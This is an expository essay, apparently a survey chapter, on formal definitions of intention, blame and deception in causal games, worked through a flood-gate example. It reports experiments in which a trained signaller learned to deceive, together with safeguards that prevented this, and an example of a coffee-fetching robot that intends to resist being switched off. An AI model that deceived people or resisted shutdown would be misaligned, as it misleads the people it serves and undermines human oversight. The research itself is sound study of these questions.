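Someone who assumes a different equilibrium can dispute any of these figures. For two keepers, the dispute is mostly about what they were doing before the flood. Suppose we give the three equilibria equal weight and then see both gates shut one evening. The equilibrium in which both are always shut then has probability 0.61. The one in which each opens with probability 0.2 has probability 0.39, since it leaves both gates shut 64% of the time. After ten such evenings, the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01.

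Which equilibrium Ana and Ben were in affects one measure more than the other. For leaving her gate shut on one evening, with Ben's strategy fixed, Ana's δ is 0 in the first equilibrium and 0.2 in the second, so whether she has any blame at all depends on the equilibrium. Under the pre-policy measure, which considers what an announcement would have achieved, her δ is 1 in the first and 0.96 in the second. These values are close because Ben has only one best response to a gate that he knows will be open.

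With more agents, the others' response to the announcement is also uncertain. Suppose Dan keeps a third gate, and the valley floods unless all three are open. The payoffs are as before, and all three gates stay shut. If Ana had announced that she would always open, Ben and Dan would have played the original two-gate game. They might both have stayed at home, both have opened, or each have opened with probability 0.2. Ana's δ is therefore 0, 1 or 0.04, respectively.

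A prosecutor would presumably choose the value 1 and Ana's lawyer the value 0. The lawyer could argue for the lowest value from the principle behind Blackstone consistency, that uncertainty should not increase anyone's blame. The prosecutor could reply that Ben and Dan would have done best if both had opened, so Ana had every reason to expect them to. The payoffs don't settle this, but evidence about how Ben and Dan had managed in similar situations might.

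The uncertainty disappears if two keepers make the announcement together, because the third keeper's only best response is then to open. Any two of them could therefore have saved the valley. Naumov and Tao's test would require all three, since two open gates don't guarantee the valley's safety if the third keeper might stay at home out of spite. Assuming rational responses gives smaller coalitions more power and spreads individual blame more widely.

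The shares then depend on which pairs could have made a joint announcement. Suppose that a lone announcement would have achieved nothing, and that Ana and Dan are not on speaking terms, so they can act together only if Ben carries messages between them. Ana and Ben could have prevented the flood, and so could Ben and Dan, but Ana and Dan could not. Ben makes the group able to prevent the flood whenever he joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so his share is 2/3. Ana does so only when she joins second, straight after Ben, which happens in one order, so her share is 1/6. Dan's share is the same as Ana's.

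If all three had been on good terms, each would have had a 1/3 share of the blame. Ana and Dan's quarrel halved each of their shares, and Ben's doubled because he stayed friends with both. Ben arguably had the best opportunity to prevent the flood and wasted it. But Ana and Dan could also have ended their quarrel, though perhaps it would have hurt their pride. If the model includes making up as a possible act with a low cost, they could form a coalition and the shares would return to nearly 1/3 each.

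## Intention when other agents respond, 2023 onwards

The speculator privately pays Ben to leave his gate shut because he wants Ben to leave it shut, and the 2018 test of intention gives the same result. Suppose a flood is worth 50 to the speculator and Ana's gate is open. Paying Ben 9 leaves the speculator with 41, and offering nothing leaves him with 0. If Ben's gate were going to stay shut anyway, offering nothing would leave him with 50. Under the test, the speculator therefore intends Ben to leave his gate shut, and by the same calculation he intends the flood.

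In these models, an agent can intend another person's act when that act depends on the agent's own act. In the original story, what Ben did with his gate did not depend on what Ana did with hers, so she could not intend anything about it.

### Ana opens her gate so that Ben will follow

Suppose now that Ben can see Ana's gate and opens his exactly when she opens hers. Ana knows this and opens hers, so the valley stays dry and she gets −2. The question is whether leaving her gate shut becomes at least as good as −2 once we fix some effect of opening it:

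| What we fix | Ana's payoff from leaving her gate shut | At least −2? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | No |
| The valley, dry | 0 | Yes |
| Ben's gate, open | −10 | No |

Ana intends to avert the flood, because she would rather leave her gate shut if the valley were safe anyway. She does not intend Ben to open his gate, because his gate alone does not stop the flood. If his gate alone were enough and hers were only a signal to him, leaving hers shut would be worth 0 when his was fixed open, and she would intend both to avert the flood and to get Ben to open his gate.

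The verdict on the first case is hard to accept, since Ana opened her gate where Ben could see it because he would follow. It also conflicts with a requirement Ashton proposed for legal definitions of intent, which is that someone who intends a result also intends whatever they must first bring about to get it.

A wider reference set removes the conflict. Suppose Ana could also have opened her gate after dark, when Ben would not have seen it and would have left his shut. That would have been worth −12, but with Ben's gate fixed open it would have been worth −2, the same as what she did. When the reference set includes this option, she therefore intends Ben to open his gate. As with the man who chose between two jobs, "Why did you open your gate?" and "Why did you open it where Ben could see?" have different answers.

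The test can also count an effect as intended when it is not. Suppose either gate is enough to keep the valley dry, and Ben still copies Ana. His open gate adds nothing to hers. But if it were going to be open anyway, she could leave hers shut, so the test implies that she intends him to open it. The test detects whether an effect could have replaced the agent's act, not whether the agent was relying on that effect. This is also why it fails when both gates are needed, since Ana then relies on Ben opening his gate, but his open gate could not replace hers.

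Another definition does better on both cases. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), Quillien and German tested, with good results, the idea that an agent intended something if the agent's attitude towards that thing caused it to happen. When both gates are needed, Ana wants Ben to open his gate, so she opens hers where he can see it, and this leads him to open his. When either gate is enough, she has no such wish. The drawback is that we need to know her attitude to each step of her plan, whereas the 2018 test needs only her beliefs and utilities.

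### Getting in another agent's way

Hammond and colleagues restate the 2018 definition of intention for causal games, holding the other agents' strategies fixed. They reuse the two robots from their example of blame. The second robot can obstruct the first by patrolling, which gives the first a payoff of 0. They conclude that the second robot does not intend the obstruction. If its own payoff were fixed at what patrolling would give it, it would have no reason to patrol, so it intends to affect only its own payoff.

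Fixing an agent's payoff always removes the agent's reason to act, so we learn little about obstruction from this argument. The conclusion follows more directly from the graph, in which the first robot's payoff has no influence on the second robot's. Fixing the first robot's payoff could therefore never change what the second robot prefers, so no minimal set includes that payoff.

By the same reasoning, a spiteful robot would not count as intending to lower another agent's payoff. Hammond and colleagues assume that payoff variables influence nothing else, so no agent in a causal game can intend another agent's payoff as such. To represent spite, the modeller has to add a separate variable for the obstruction and make the second robot's payoff depend on it.

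### The 2024 definition

Ward and colleagues keep the idea behind the 2018 test but apply it to particular outcomes in particular contexts. In one of their examples, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. He intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. The 2018 definition of intending an outcome selects the value with the highest expected utility, so if the mines are more often in the east, it implies that he only ever intends the submarines to go east.

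The main example is an algorithm that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches this preference or is addictive. The algorithm earns 1 if the user watches. In one variant, the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This is the best result for the algorithm, but the algorithm can't cause it. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

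Under the 2024 definition, an agent with strategy s intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in a context e if:

- some set of variables Y contains O, and each variable in Y has a set of contexts attached to it, which includes e for every variable in O;
- some alternative strategy in the reference set would be at least as good as s if each variable in Y took, in its own contexts, the value that s would give it;
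- no smaller set of variables or contexts meets the second condition.

For the spy, this gives "east" in the contexts where the mines are in the east. The contexts in which the user falls asleep are excluded, because fixing an outcome that would happen anyway changes nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world, so an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect. They also prove that an outcome can be intended only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility.

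The new definition does not change the verdict on Ana's first case. Ben is certain to copy her, so there are no contexts to tell apart, and the calculation is the same as in the table. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures means as well as ends. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if that step were guaranteed. But this requires an alternative strategy that skips one step and keeps the others, which for Ana would be opening her gate unseen.

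The third condition seems to apply to one alternative at a time, whereas the 2018 definition uses the best act in the whole reference set. This change would be an improvement, because Daniel the philanthropist would intend to support both schools and clinics even with every other act in the reference set. Comparing his act with doing nothing would be enough to establish that intention. The recommender example appears to need this reading too. Showing users what they prefer earns the algorithm as much as showing them addictive videos, so if only that alternative counted, the algorithm would intend nothing.

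But picking out contexts creates a new difficulty. In the version where Ben opens his gate on 20% of evenings whatever Ana does, on 40% only if she opens hers, and on 40% never, opening is worth −2 − 4 = −6 to Ana and leaving her gate shut is worth −10. If we fix the valley as dry on the evenings when Ben opens only if she does, leaving her gate shut is worth −6, which is just enough to match opening. If we fix it as dry only on the evenings when he would open anyway, leaving her gate shut is worth −8, which is too low.

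The only minimal set therefore consists of the evenings when Ben needs her lead. On the other evenings when the valley stays dry, Ana does not intentionally avert the flood, although her gate was just as necessary. Suppose the modeller splits the evenings when Ben needs her lead into two equally likely kinds, according to whether he is tired or forgetful. There are now three kinds of dry evening, each with probability 20%, and any two are enough. Each kind belongs to some minimal set, so Ana intentionally averts the flood on all of them, even though the reason Ben needs a lead should have no bearing on what she intends.

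### Deception

One use of these definitions is to define deception, which involves getting someone else to choose in a certain way. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward and three others. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
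- the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the signaller does not believe it.

Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had seen that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the proposition was false.

In the first example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 for escaping attack and 1 for matching its action to its type, by defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

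This strategy is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to the signaller. Honestly retreating when weak would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target never attacked, the honest strategy would be worth 3, so the signaller intends the target not to attack. A weak signaller that defends also meets the other conditions, because the target acts as though it had seen a strong signaller.

The third condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its type, even though it knows that it is weak. The conditions also don't require the signaller to have caused the false belief, so someone who gets another person to act by relying on a mistake that person had already made could count as deceiving them. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* avoids this with a definition adapted partly from the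 same work: attempting to systematically cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome.

Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller in two small games. In the second, the target bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only the signaller sees. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive in both games.

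One safeguard removed the signaller's influence on the target during training. This produced the best honest strategy in the first game, but in the second the signaller learned nothing, because influencing the target was its only way to earn any reward. The other checked each improved strategy for deception in every possible context, rejected the deceptive ones, and found the best honest strategy in both games. These games are simple enough to solve by hand, and the target's strategy stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show what happens when a target learns to distrust the signals.

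### Inferring intention from behaviour

An AI system's beliefs and utilities are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its strategy. The same rules about minimal sets apply. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses an optimal strategy after every possible intervention and departs from the alternative only for a strictly higher utility.

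We could test Ana by guaranteeing that the valley will stay dry, in which case she leaves her gate shut. If we instead guarantee only that Ben's gate will be open, she still opens hers but no longer minds whether he sees. An observer who recorded only the position of her gate would miss that second change.

Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run to the end of the level. It still ran to the end when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its strategy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, so by this definition it intended to get the coin. The definition requires checking every larger set of outcomes,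 which Ward and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible.

They then test GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, by adding to a prompt a statement that some outcome is already guaranteed:

| Situation | First response | What they added | Response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
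| GPT-4 has to make a user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting |
| The same | The same | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses |

By the definition, GPT-4 intended the first user to seek help and the second to say "banana", but did not intend anyone to say "apple". In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, so "monkey" counts as an intended means.

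These demonstrations use single exchanges with no repeated samples, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether the meaning of an answer had changed.

The last row of the table shows a deeper problem with the definition, which, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A control prompt that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge of it would help separate these effects, as the placebo reruns do for failures in teams of agents.

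Some later work questions how much an agent must understand to have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that agents can have intentions even if they learn which acts bring reward without learning to predict what those acts will do. Someone else, however, must do the causal analysis that reveals the intentions. This fits the behavioural definition but is hard to reconcile with the subjective one, which needs the agent's own causal model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also takes a functional view and proposes an "intention quotient".

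### Comparing whole strategies

Ward and colleagues define intention for strategies, so what an agent intends can depend on what it knows when it acts. Suppose again that Ben always opens, that the river is high one night in ten, and that the valley can flood only on those nights. Ana opens only when the river is high. When her strategy is compared with never opening, she intends to avert the flood on high-river nights, and when it is compared with always opening, she intends to spare herself effort on the other nights.

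Their model has a single decision-maker, so it treats other people's strategies as fixed. Letting them respond can change what an agent intends. For example, when the speculator makes his offer to Ben in public, Ana leaves her gate shut too. If we hold her strategy fixed at opening the gate, the speculator can't intend anything about it. If we let her strategy respond to the offer, then fixing her gate shut would flood the valley without his having to pay anybody, and he would get 50 instead of 41. He therefore intends Ana to stay at home as well.

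This repeats the error about the superfluous gate, because Ben's shut gate was enough without Ana's. Comparing the public offer with a private one gives a better answer. The speculator would get 41 either way, so he intends nothing by making the offer public.

When other agents can change their strategies in response, we also have to decide whether they know which outcome we have fixed. Suppose Ana announces that she will always open her gate, so Ben opens his, and that his company at the gates is worth 3 to her. Her payoff is −2 + 3 = 1. If she instead announced that she would open it half the time, Ben would still come, but the valley would flood half the time, and her expected payoff would be −1 − 5 + 3 = −3.

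If we now fix the valley as dry and Ben doesn't know this, he comes anyway, and the half-time rule is worth 2 to Ana. That is better than 1, so she intends only to avert the flood. If Ben does know, he stays at home and the rule is worth −1. It rises to 2 only if we fix both the dry valley and Ben's opening, so she intends both. I think the first version is usually better, because it changes only the outcome we are asking about and not Ben's information.

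### What a group intends

Friedenberg and Halpern left the utility function out of the epistemic state because they needed only probabilities and costs to define group blame. The 2018 and 2024 tests of intention compare expected utilities, so they need a utility function. Friedenberg and Halpern's framework can therefore measure how much a pair of keepers is to blame for a flood, but it can't determine whether the pair intended it.

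The simplest repair is to give the group a utility function, such as the sum of its members' payoffs, and treat it as one agent. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a grudge against the valley, and each would gain 5 from a flood. Each is sure that the other's gate will stay shut, so both leave their own shut. Taken alone, each intends only to spare themselves effort, because the flood is coming whatever they do. As a pair they get 10. Opening both gates would give them −4, which would rise to 6 if the flood were held fixed, or to 0 if only their effort were held at nothing. It matches the 10 they actually get only if both are fixed, so compared with opening both gates, the pair intends the flood. This seems right, and no test applied to each keeper separately would show it.

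When utilities are summed, a group can also be said to intend an outcome that one member does not want. The speculator and Ben together gain 50 − 10 = 40 from the flood, since the payment between them cancels out, so as a pair they intend the flood. Considered individually, Ben intends to get the money and save himself some effort. He would prefer to be paid and have the valley stay dry.

Another repair is to require each member to intend the outcome. This rules out the speculator and Ben jointly intending the flood, but it also rules out the two keepers with a grudge. It also counts people who have nothing to do with each other as intending an outcome jointly. If Ana and Ben have never met, and each opens a gate every evening expecting the other to do the same, both intend to avert the flood, but they hardly intend it together.

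*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) separates two cases that matching would treat as the same. An agent has a coordinated intention if it plans to achieve something by using what it knows of other agents' intentions, as Ana does when she counts on Ben to follow. A group intends something cooperatively if its members' intentions, carried out together, bring it about, and this requires their active cooperation. The formula for a group plan requires only that the event follows whenever the members act on their intentions, so it would need a further condition to exclude side effects. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) gives a logic in which an agent can intend something without intending its side effects, but leaves extending the logic to several agents for future work.

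Philosophers have mostly looked for something stronger than matching. The best-known account is Michael Bratman's, which *collective goals* describes as building shared intentions from ordinary individual ones with interlocking contents. Roughly, Ana and Ben share an intention to keep the valley dry when each intends that the two of them do so, each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, and both know this. Other philosophers hold that a shared intention belongs to a plural subject, involves obligations between the members, or comes from reasoning about what "we" should do.

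Bratman's account requires people to intend each other's contributions. The 2018 test can miss such intentions when every contribution is needed, as is often the case in shared tasks. When both gates were needed, it implied that Ana did not intend Ben to open his. To avoid this result, the reference set has to include doing one's own part without bringing in the other person.

With that addition, causal games can represent much of what Bratman requires, because they have a variable for Ben's decision rule as well as one for his act. Suppose both keepers would otherwise leave their gates shut, and Ana promises Ben that she will open hers. Opening without the promise would be worth −12 to her, but −2 if Ben's rule were fixed at opening. She therefore intends him to adopt that rule. If he makes the same promise for the same reason, their intentions interlock. The model still cannot represent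 that each knows what the other intends.

Blomberg's *Intentional cooperation* argues that people can cooperate without intentions about intentions, by acting as if to achieve the goal of a single, properly functioning body that they would be part of. This is close to giving the group a utility function, except that the members themselves have to act with that goal.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned a similar idea into a computer model in 2016. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, an agent infers the intentions of others, decides whether to cooperate or compete with them, and plans accordingly. An agent that plans cooperatively works out what the group should do and carries out its own part.

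The inference could change what Ana does at the gates. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that Ben is cooperative and always opens, and that otherwise he opens with probability 0.1. She expects him to open with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, just below the 0.2 at which opening becomes worthwhile for her. If she then sees him open once, the probability that he is cooperative rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. She now expects him to open with probability 0.57, so she opens too.

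The three repairs give these answers about whether a group intends an outcome:

| Case | Summed utility | Matching intentions | Shared intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben agree to open, to avert the flood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They have never met, and each opens expecting the other to | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both have a grudge and, without any agreement, leave their gates shut | Yes | No | No |
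| The speculator pays Ben to let the valley flood | Yes | No | No |

The third case is the most troubling for assigning blame, because two people who both wanted the flood and helped cause it escape blame on two of the three accounts. One could use the summed utility but also require every member to prefer the outcome for its own sake. The keepers with a grudge would then intend the flood as a pair, but the speculator and Ben would not. The strangers who open their gates would still count as intending a dry valley together, which seems a minor flaw when nobody is being blamed for it.

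*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) draws on Ward and colleagues' work and on the philosophical literature on shared intention. The question of whether a group is an agent comes before the question of what it intends. For example, the utilities of two keepers who have never met can be added together even if nothing makes the keepers act on the total.
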